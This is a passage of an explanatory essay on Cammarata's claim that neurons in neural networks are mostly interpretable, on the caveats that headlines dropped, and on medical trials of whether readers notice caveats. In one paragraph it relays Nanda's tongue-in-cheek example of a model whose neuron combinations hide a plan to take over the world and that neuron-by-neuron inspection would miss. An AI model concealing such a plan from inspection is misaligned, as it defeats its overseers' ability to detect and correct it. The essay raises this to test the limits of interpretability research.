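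The V-shape reading also fits images unrelated to cats or cars, such as the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and it explains why round things suppress the neuron. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another case from later in the essay. A neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on coded strings in web addresses and on some Bengali, and Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also supported the "pr" reading. This case is more convincing because anyone can check a decoding, and Cammarata couldn't choose the result.

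### One way of learning or two

Cammarata describes superposition as a second way of learning. A network first groups related things together, and starts putting unrelated things in the same neuron only when it runs out of neurons. Many such combinations would work equally well, so researchers would learn almost nothing about how the network works from which things share a neuron, and would first need SAEs to separate them. If networks never learn in this second way, researchers can study the neurons directly.

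Cammarata thinks most apparently polysemantic neurons come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things too. His example is a neuron in a language model that first responded to the letters "iy", then also to the word "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

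Cammarata similarly reinterprets a second famous example, from *Zoom In*, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. He and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read out, but he now writes that nothing reads that combination. According to Gao, the neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, and they pass the signal on to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata says he never saw another circuit of this kind and doesn't know of anyone publishing one.

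Besides these examples, the case for superposition also rested on small artificial networks, built by an Anthropic team in 2022, that stored more concepts than they had neurons. So Cammarata also needed evidence about what real networks do when they have too few neurons for their concepts. He gave InceptionV1 later improvements in network design, without changing its size or training data, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, but he found no neurons that combined unrelated things.

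The harshest of these tests cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One replaced about ten separate detectors for curves at different angles, and two responded to various kinds of circle.

This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't automatically produce a jumble. But superposition is supposed to work for concepts that rarely appear together, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. A network that used one neuron for two kinds of curve would confuse them constantly, so even a believer in superposition might not expect to find it in an early layer of an image network. Rare facts in a language model would be a harder test of Cammarata's view.

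Neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* described three of them in 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, says that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Cammarata's examples remove some of the evidence for the hypothesis but don't show that it is false, because a network with tidy neurons could still store more concepts in combinations of those neurons.

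### 1.7, 70 and 90 per cent

The figures that drew the most attention concern language models. Cammarata writes that his 2023 project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His newer figures count neuron poles. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each extreme is a pole. From "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, he now estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

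The original model, GPT-2 XL, has 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now reckons about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the result by only about four points either way. Because the model is the same, the jump from 1.7 to 70 per cent can't be due to newer models being easier to read.

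The two figures may differ because they measure different things, though. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron and then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation. A neuron counted as interpretable if the predictions were good enough. The new figure counts neurons with one main meaning. A neuron could easily have one main meaning and still fail the old test, because a short description may not predict exactly where and how strongly the neuron fires. To compare the two years fairly, somebody would have to run the 2023 test on the new explanations of GPT-2 XL.

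The 90 per cent figure also comes from a newer and much larger model, and it allows "small related offshoots". It counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes. If the two poles were independent, only about 81 per cent of neurons would have a single main job at each end. Thezvi, who liked the essay, wrote that there had been no "apples-to-apples jump from 1.7% to 90%".

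Cammarata explains much of this in a footnote. The share depends on how weak an activation a researcher counts, and on "what you view as 'one thing'". A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he says these samples were relatively small.

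According to the same footnote, Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and a draft of the essay left it out. He added one because early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number". News reports then repeated the number widely, usually without the footnote.

### Where the essay put its caveats

The essay has plenty of caveats, and they vary a good deal in how much they tell the reader.

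| Place | Claim | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Neural networks are already clean | None |
| Beside the title | The essay as a whole | "working hypothesis" |
| Subtitle | "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters" | None |
| Opening summary | The outlook for interpretability is far better than he feared | "I've come to believe", "may be" |
| Main figures | About 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job | "preliminary", "we estimate", "roughly" |
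| Footnote to the figures | The same | The share depends on the criteria, and is only "a broad pointer" |
| Last step of the overall argument | Studying a network's own neurons might be most of what researchers need | "Highly speculative" |

The label "working hypothesis" beside the title covers the whole essay, so it doesn't help a reader tell the stronger claims from the weaker ones. It applies both to the results of retraining InceptionV1 many times, which Cammarata could inspect, and to his hope that the whole field may soon become tractable, which is a guess. He does separate the two in the body, where he gives the guess its own warning.

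The subtitle, "We can now understand most neurons", is harder to defend than the title. "Clean" is too vague for many readers to mistake it for a measurement. The subtitle sounds like a result, but the evidence for it is a preliminary estimate of how many poles have one main job. Knowing a neuron's main job is only part of understanding it, as Cammarata argues elsewhere in the essay. He writes that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them as controlling what flows through the network, so that monosemanticity, which the 90 per cent figure is meant to estimate, is "almost the wrong question".

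He revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that neuron 4e:55 does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The first version had said "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". The revised claim is more modest and closer to what researchers had said since 2017, though it keeps the important point that the mixture isn't arbitrary. But nearly every news report had used this example, and most of those reports appeared in the first five days.

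### A historic moment or a hunch

The most excited reactions came from people at OpenAI. Dean W. Ball wrote that it might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". An employee who posts as roon expected people to remember it as a major moment in scientific history, and added that "we can start making alignment into a 'normal science'".

Cammarata had used the phrase "normal science" for the study of a network's neurons and circuits. Roon applied it to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Roon's post implied that the result was relevant to safety, and no caveat about thresholds or weak activations would have prevented that. Roon had also talked to Cammarata beforehand and thought Cammarata had been underselling the result.

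Interpretability researchers were calmer. Evžen Wybitul reported that in his feed, OpenAI staff from outside the field were ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, said it was fine.

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thought Cammarata defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The essay partly supports this objection. When a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata wants researchers to count it as a single neuron "with a few grouped meanings", because the network treats those meanings as similar. That may well be true, but researchers would then need a test to tell a group of meanings from a mixture. Without one, a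 researcher who can't find the connection can always conclude that he hasn't looked hard enough.

Nanda's other objection has more to do with safety. Understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. If dangerous behaviour depends on combinations, a list of well-labelled neurons won't reveal it.

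*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that quoted two harsher critics. Potts said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

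Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent probably measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. A person could know the main job of most workers in a large company without knowing how the company makes any of its decisions. Hilton's complaint is about framing, and it is strongest against the subtitle. Potts's description is fairer to the forecast, which Cammarata himself calls highly speculative, than to the experiments on InceptionV1, which are much more than a hunch.

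Cammarata accepted part of the criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news wasn't a full solution, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. He also thought his message offered hope to AI safety researchers, who had little. His employer also had an interest in a hopeful message, since investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February.

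### What reached the headlines

Journalists could easily have copied the two-word caveat next to the title. None of the headlines below included it, though several contained other hedges.

MIT Technology Review called the essay "The explosive claim that's upended the AI world", which at least identifies it as a claim. *Media Monitor* summarised that article under a quieter headline, in which a researcher claims that AI models may be easier to understand. Hindustan Times also used "may" and ended its article by calling the work "a mere glimmer of light amid the AI gloom", but it never used the label either.

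*Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, did best at preserving caveats. The headline says that a new theory may help to decipher AI's "thinking". The body calls the theory a working hypothesis and explains that Cammarata separates observations from explanations and speculation. It also repeats a caveat Anthropic had made more than two years earlier, in its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, that its features didn't in themselves demonstrate an improvement in safety.

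Other outlets left more of the caveats to the body of the article. The headline of Xataka's Spanish-language article *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* says that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem of understanding AI, while the text describes a very ambitious hypothesis with no definitive proof. IBTimes UK attributes the claim to Cammarata in its headline, puts Nanda's objection directly underneath and calls the audit preliminary in its first sentence, but the words "working hypothesis" come near the end.

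Gao's headline is the least careful. It says that everything has been overturned, that AI is not a black box and that 99 per cent of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay, the figure of 99 to 100 per cent applies only to the last layer of an improved image-recognition network. Gao's article reports this correctly, but its headline generalises the result to AI as a whole. In Romania, Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii" IA influențează temerile* links the theory to fears that AI could destroy humanity. It also quotes a "researcher", described in the article itself as an AI analyst, who finds the theory's importance hard to overstate.

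Some of these articles kept the label in the body, but none kept it in the title, though eight headlines are too few to generalize from. Researchers preserved it better. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a technical paper from November 2026, says that Cammarata "proposes" recursive generalization as the source of much apparent polysemanticity.

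### The companion paper

Cammarata had promised a technical paper on language models, and Goodfire published it on 10 November under a less provocative title than the essay's. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), with Cammarata among its five authors, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. The paper set out three ways neurons could have been hopeless to interpret: single neurons might rarely do anything identifiable, they might fire strongly on too many different things, or nobody might be able to describe them precisely enough to predict their behavior.

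To test the first possibility, the team switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. This partly justifies Cammarata's habit of giving weak activations less weight. But the error is averaged over ordinary text, so a rare behaviour that relied on weak activations could disappear without noticeably raising the average.

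For the second, the team traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output. It then grouped the firings in which the neuron had the same role and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

For the third, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways:

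- Another model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- From the descriptions, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

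The repair test is the most impressive, because a vague or wrong description would give the wrong activations and repair little. It is also the most similar to the 2023 test that only 1.7 per cent of neurons passed, although it covers only strong activations. The 95 per cent figure comes from an easier task. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so the one-word description "Colorado" would score well even if the neuron responded equally to Utah.

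The team answers Nanda's objection to the definition of "one meaning" fairly well. It concedes that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one calls a single concept, and it instead counts computational roles, which it can trace through the network. It also writes that "Some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". The team ran random-direction baselines too, which are needed given Bolukbasi's results, but the abstract reports the successes without the baseline results.

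Tracing circuits shows how a neuron works with its neighbours, but describing neurons one at a time still doesn't rule out Nanda's dangerous combination. The paper also does little to explain how a whole model reaches a decision, which was Hilton's concern. Its main results all come from a model with 35 billion parameters, although the essay's subtitle referred to models with trillions, and Cammarata had said the companion paper would cover one of them, Kimi K3, in more detail.

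Support also came from outside Goodfire, in a study from the fellowship programme at Anthropic, a company that had put years of work into SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. Using the J-lens, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

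Their first example, however, raises the argument about definitions again. A neuron in a small Llama model adds "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking at the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic, while someone looking at the output would say its one job is to make the model say "John". The J-lens reads directions as words, so its results fit the second description better. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to predict the next word, but one who wants to know whether the model is representing hacking or scripture would need other evidence.

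Neurons have not made trained dictionaries redundant either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate what a layer computes. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoders' features, many of which turned out to be essentially ordinary neurons. The remaining features varied between training runs, which supports Cammarata's suspicion of such tools, but they also included many interpretable concepts that the individual neurons did not provide.

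## Experiments on whether readers notice caveats

Cammarata put his most informative caveat in a footnote, and Anthropic's researchers put their largest one near the end of a very long paper. Researchers who defend such papers assume that readers will find the caveat and adjust their beliefs, while critics assume that most won't. Medical researchers have tested similar assumptions by giving people different versions of the same text.

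Some of this evidence comes from randomised trials, which randomly assign readers to different versions of a text, so a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the text. The rest comes from observational studies, which compare existing texts and can show that two kinds of exaggeration occur together, but not that one causes the other.

### Adding a caveat or changing the claim

Medical guidelines recommend mentioning the limits of the evidence in the abstract of a systematic review, a study that pools earlier ones. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial of whether this changes what readers think. The researchers took 30 abstracts that favoured a treatment and made two versions of each, one with a limitations section of about 27 words and one without. Three hundred clinicians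 who had published clinical trials each read one abstract. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average confidence in the results was 4.6 without the section and 4.4 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The researchers added the limitations section before the conclusion, which they left unchanged. One abstract warned that the pooled studies were small and that none was blinded, then concluded as firmly as before that the treatment worked better. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper similarly has a limitations section but states its key results at the top without qualification. The trial doesn't prove that limitations sections are useless, because the readers were experts who weren't very confident to begin with, and the 95 per cent confidence interval allows for a drop of up to 0.74 points.

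Isabelle Boutron, who also worked on that trial, led another in 2014 that changed the claim itself. Her team chose abstracts of cancer trials where the treatment had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome, but the conclusions contained spin, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results do. Half of 300 clinicians read an original abstract and half read one rewritten without the spin. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average rating of the treatment's benefit as 3.6 out of 10 with spin and 2.9 without. Clinicians who read the spin also thought the trial was less rigorous, but were more interested in reading the full paper. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and still rated the treatment higher.

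The two trials don't quite show that rewriting a claim works while adding a caveat doesn't. Spin had an effect of 0.71 points, and Yavchitz's team couldn't rule out an effect that large for limitations sections.

*Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) reports a different result from a randomised trial with 567 Japanese primary-care doctors. The researchers made sure that every abstract gave its main result, even if the conclusion then overstated it. The overstatement made almost no difference to how beneficial the doctors thought the treatment was, and they rated the overstated conclusions about one point less valid. Readers can apparently correct for an overstated conclusion when the number that contradicts it appears a few lines above.

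Of the 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 127 still gave it 5 or more out of 10 for validity. Doctors who had led clinical research were more likely to give it a low score (67 per cent, compared with 49 per cent of the others). But they were also harsher on sound abstracts, with 50 per cent (47 of 94) giving these a score of 5 or more, compared with 60 per cent (112 of 187) of doctors without that experience. This comparison is observational, but it suggests that expert readers may discount all abstracts a little, whether or not they are overstated.

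### From press release to news story

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues looked at 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

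| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the press release did | News stories containing it, if the press release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Stronger claims of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Applying animal or cell results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

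The odds are the number of stories with the exaggeration divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio compares the odds for the two kinds of press release. The associations are very large but observational, and press officers and journalists may be prone to exaggerate some research in the same way. Sumner and colleagues nevertheless place most of the responsibility on scientists, who usually help draft press releases and approve them. Exaggerated press releases didn't get significantly more coverage than others.

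An earlier, smaller observational study, *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, traces the problem to the abstract. Of 17 medical trials with spin in the abstract, 16 had the same spin in the press release and the news. Of 24 trials without it, three had spin in the press release.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases just before publication. The researchers suggested changes to each release, with the type of change chosen at random. For some releases, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, so that "increases cancer risk" became "may increase cancer risk" if the study had found only a correlation. For others, they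 suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The rest got both suggestions or only a trivial change of wording. The offices could refuse any change. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

One analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned, whatever the press offices did with the suggestions. The other compares press releases by their final content, so it is observational.

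| News stories with | Randomised comparison: suggestion made or not | Observational comparison: press release had it or not |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matches the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claims that match the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it was small. It came mostly from the press releases that received both suggestions. The trial was unlikely to show more, because many press offices were already writing cautiously without help and others turned the suggestions down. The large differences all come from the observational comparison, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, though they argue that the link is probably causal because journalists read press releases.

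In the observational data, four in five news stories left out a press release's separate caveat about cause and effect. When the press release's main claim was cautious, about two-thirds of stories kept it that way, although over a third of stories matched the evidence even when the press release didn't. Researchers who want a limit to reach the public would do better to put it in the main claim, because a journalist would have to reword the claim to remove it.

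Caution did not detectably reduce news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55 per cent of press releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. When the researchers suggested the added statements, 53 per cent got into the news, compared with 56 per cent when they did not, which was not a significant difference.

### What the public makes of a caveat

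Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, tested 900 members of an online community for patients and carers. Each read one news story about a drug, either the published version, which contained spin, or a version rewritten without it. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to help patients. The average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without for stories about laboratory and animal studies, 7.6 and 5.8 for early human trials, and 7.2 and 4.9 for large randomised trials.

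These effects are two to three times as large as the one on clinicians in 2014. But the rewriting changed the headline, removed misleading passages and added cautions all at once, so nobody can tell how much the cautions contributed. One caution worth copying told readers of animal studies that fewer than 1 per cent of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. It directly addresses an inference many readers would have drawn, that the drug worked in people, even if the story never stated it.

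Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of caveats alone in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. In their first randomised experiment, people read short science stories that ended with no caveat, a general caveat saying that more research was needed, or a caveat that also gave a specific reason. On a scale from 0 to 100, the general caveat made the researchers seem about 14 points less confident, and the specific one about 19. Neither changed how interesting people found the stories. In a follow-up, the caveats didn't make the stories seem harder to understand.

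So readers do notice caveats, at least under ideal conditions. Participants clicked through each story in five short blocks, the caveat was always in the last one, and the question came immediately afterwards. Bott's team asked how confident the researchers were, but not whether participants believed the finding, and a reader can think a scientist is modest and still fully believe the finding. The team cites older experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, then learned that the closet was empty, and still blamed the cylinders.

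Another of their experiments used nonsense caveats, which didn't limit the finding at all. A story about testosterone and empathy, for example, ended by saying that "one caveat" was increased activity in a part of the brain whose function is debated. Such sentences still made the researchers seem about 6 points less confident. The same material didn't have this effect when it was introduced as an exciting development, so readers were responding partly to the word "caveat" itself.

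Editors may be stricter than readers, so the team also asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom to choose which press releases deserved a story. Caveats made no significant difference to their choices, though working journalists might be less tolerant of them. The students sometimes gave a caveat as a reason for rejecting a press release, but they mentioned factors such as novelty and audience size far more often.

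Research posts that express uncertainty do seem to spread less on social media. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score the uncertainty of more than two million Twitter posts about research. Among posts by the same person, those that were one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4 per cent fewer retweets. That finding is observational, but in a randomised experiment, 292 people were also less willing to share uncertain versions of ten posts and trusted them less.

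However, the confident versions in that experiment were badly overstated. One original post said that a study "shows" a probiotic "may" increase the absorption of amino acids. In the confident version, the study "unequivocally demonstrates" that it does so significantly, and in the uncertain version, the study "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. The experiment therefore compared hype with heavy hedging, with no ordinary careful wording in between. If a finding really is uncertain, readers are also right to trust it less.

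### The opposite mistake

Samuel Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers can also mislead people by making AI sound less capable than it is. He was writing about natural-language processing, the study of software that handles human language, where he thought a justified reaction against hype had gone too far.

Bowman's clearest example begins with a 2017 paper showing that small additions to a passage could make question-answering systems fail, though they didn't fool people. The best system scored 39 out of 100 on the harder of the paper's two tests, and by 2019 a newer system scored 69. Yet papers in 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one test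 of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of very similar design got 96 per cent.

Researchers build some tests from questions a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero however good it is, so a low score is weak evidence about ability. Bowman suggests that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

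Bowman worries most about credibility. If researchers tell a company that its system doesn't understand language, but the company can see that the system does its job, the company will be less likely to listen when the same researchers warn that the system is biased. Governments and researchers also can't prepare for powerful AI if experts keep telling them that today's AI barely works. Bowman supports this argument with examples but didn't test how readers react to underclaiming.

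He also notes that overclaiming usually concerns a researcher's own methods, while underclaiming often concerns somebody else's. That makes his paper more of a warning to interpretability's critics than a defence of researchers who don't want to add caveats. AxBench, whose abstract left out how much bad labels had hurt SAEs, is a good case for his rule about failures. But old interpretability failures don't always go away with newer models, and the one Heap and colleagues found with untrained networks got worse in larger models.

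Excessive hedging could harm interpretability in similar ways. A company that kept hearing that nobody can learn anything reliable from a model's activations might never try a probe, despite how well probes did in Google DeepMind's test. If it tried one anyway and it worked, the company might ignore a researcher's warning about when probes fail. A regulator who heard the same message would have little reason to ask companies what they had found inside their models.

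Hedging every claim equally also makes it harder to tell strong results from weak ones. If readers react to general caveats, even meaningless ones, as Bott's participants did, then blanket labels like Anthropic's lab-meeting disclaimer and Goodfire's "working hypothesis" will lower their confidence in both. Expert readers who already underrate sound work, as the Japanese doctors with research experience did, could underrate it further.

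### What carries over to a lab's blog post

None of these trials tested readers of interpretability research. Even in medicine, the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* found that only 2 of 35 reports had examined how spin affects readers. Joshi and colleagues audited interpretability papers, but they graded what researchers wrote and did not measure what readers believed afterwards.

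The evidence about wording probably carries over from university press releases to labs' blog posts, which serve the same purpose and which journalists on deadline have the same reasons to copy. The coverage of Goodfire's essay fits this pattern, since some headlines kept a "may" and none kept the separate label. Labs also have less reason than universities to fear that caution will reduce their coverage, because reporters already follow companies like Anthropic closely.

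Adams's team could correct a health press release in minutes because medical researchers broadly agree that a correlation supports "may increase" and a randomised trial supports "increases". Interpretability researchers have no such agreement on what evidence justifies "represents" or "encodes".

The readers are different too. Many people read a lab's post without a journalist in between, including engineers, investors and officials as well as the company's admirers. The Japanese trial gives some reason to think that technical readers will correct an inflated summary if the main numbers are next to it, but not that other readers will, since they may not know what the numbers mean. The trials also measured honest misunderstanding, so they provide little evidence about readers who want a particular answer, as Andreessen Horowitz did when it told the House of Lords that the black-box problem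 was solved.

Sumner's team could measure exaggeration because every press release had a peer-reviewed article behind it. The team assumed that many of the articles were already exaggerated, but someone outside the university had checked them. An AI lab often publishes the paper, writes the post and sells the model itself, with no editor who can insist on a limitations section or a milder title. Outside commentary of the kind Anthropic published in July 2026 replaces part of that check, though a company can ignore it.

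Press offices can still choose to add caveats voluntarily. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10 per cent of the press releases about observational studies from the offices in Adams's trial warned readers about cause and effect. By the time of the trial, more than 30 per cent of the drafts did so before the researchers suggested any changes. Those offices had volunteered for the trial, so they may have been unusually willing to add such warnings.

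A lab could test its own posts the same way before publishing them. It could show one group of readers the post as drafted, a second group a version with the main limitation in the headline claim, and a third group a version with the limitation only at the end. It could then ask all of them whether the company can now tell when its model is lying. Bott's first experiment took 164 people about nine minutes each and cost £1.30 per person.
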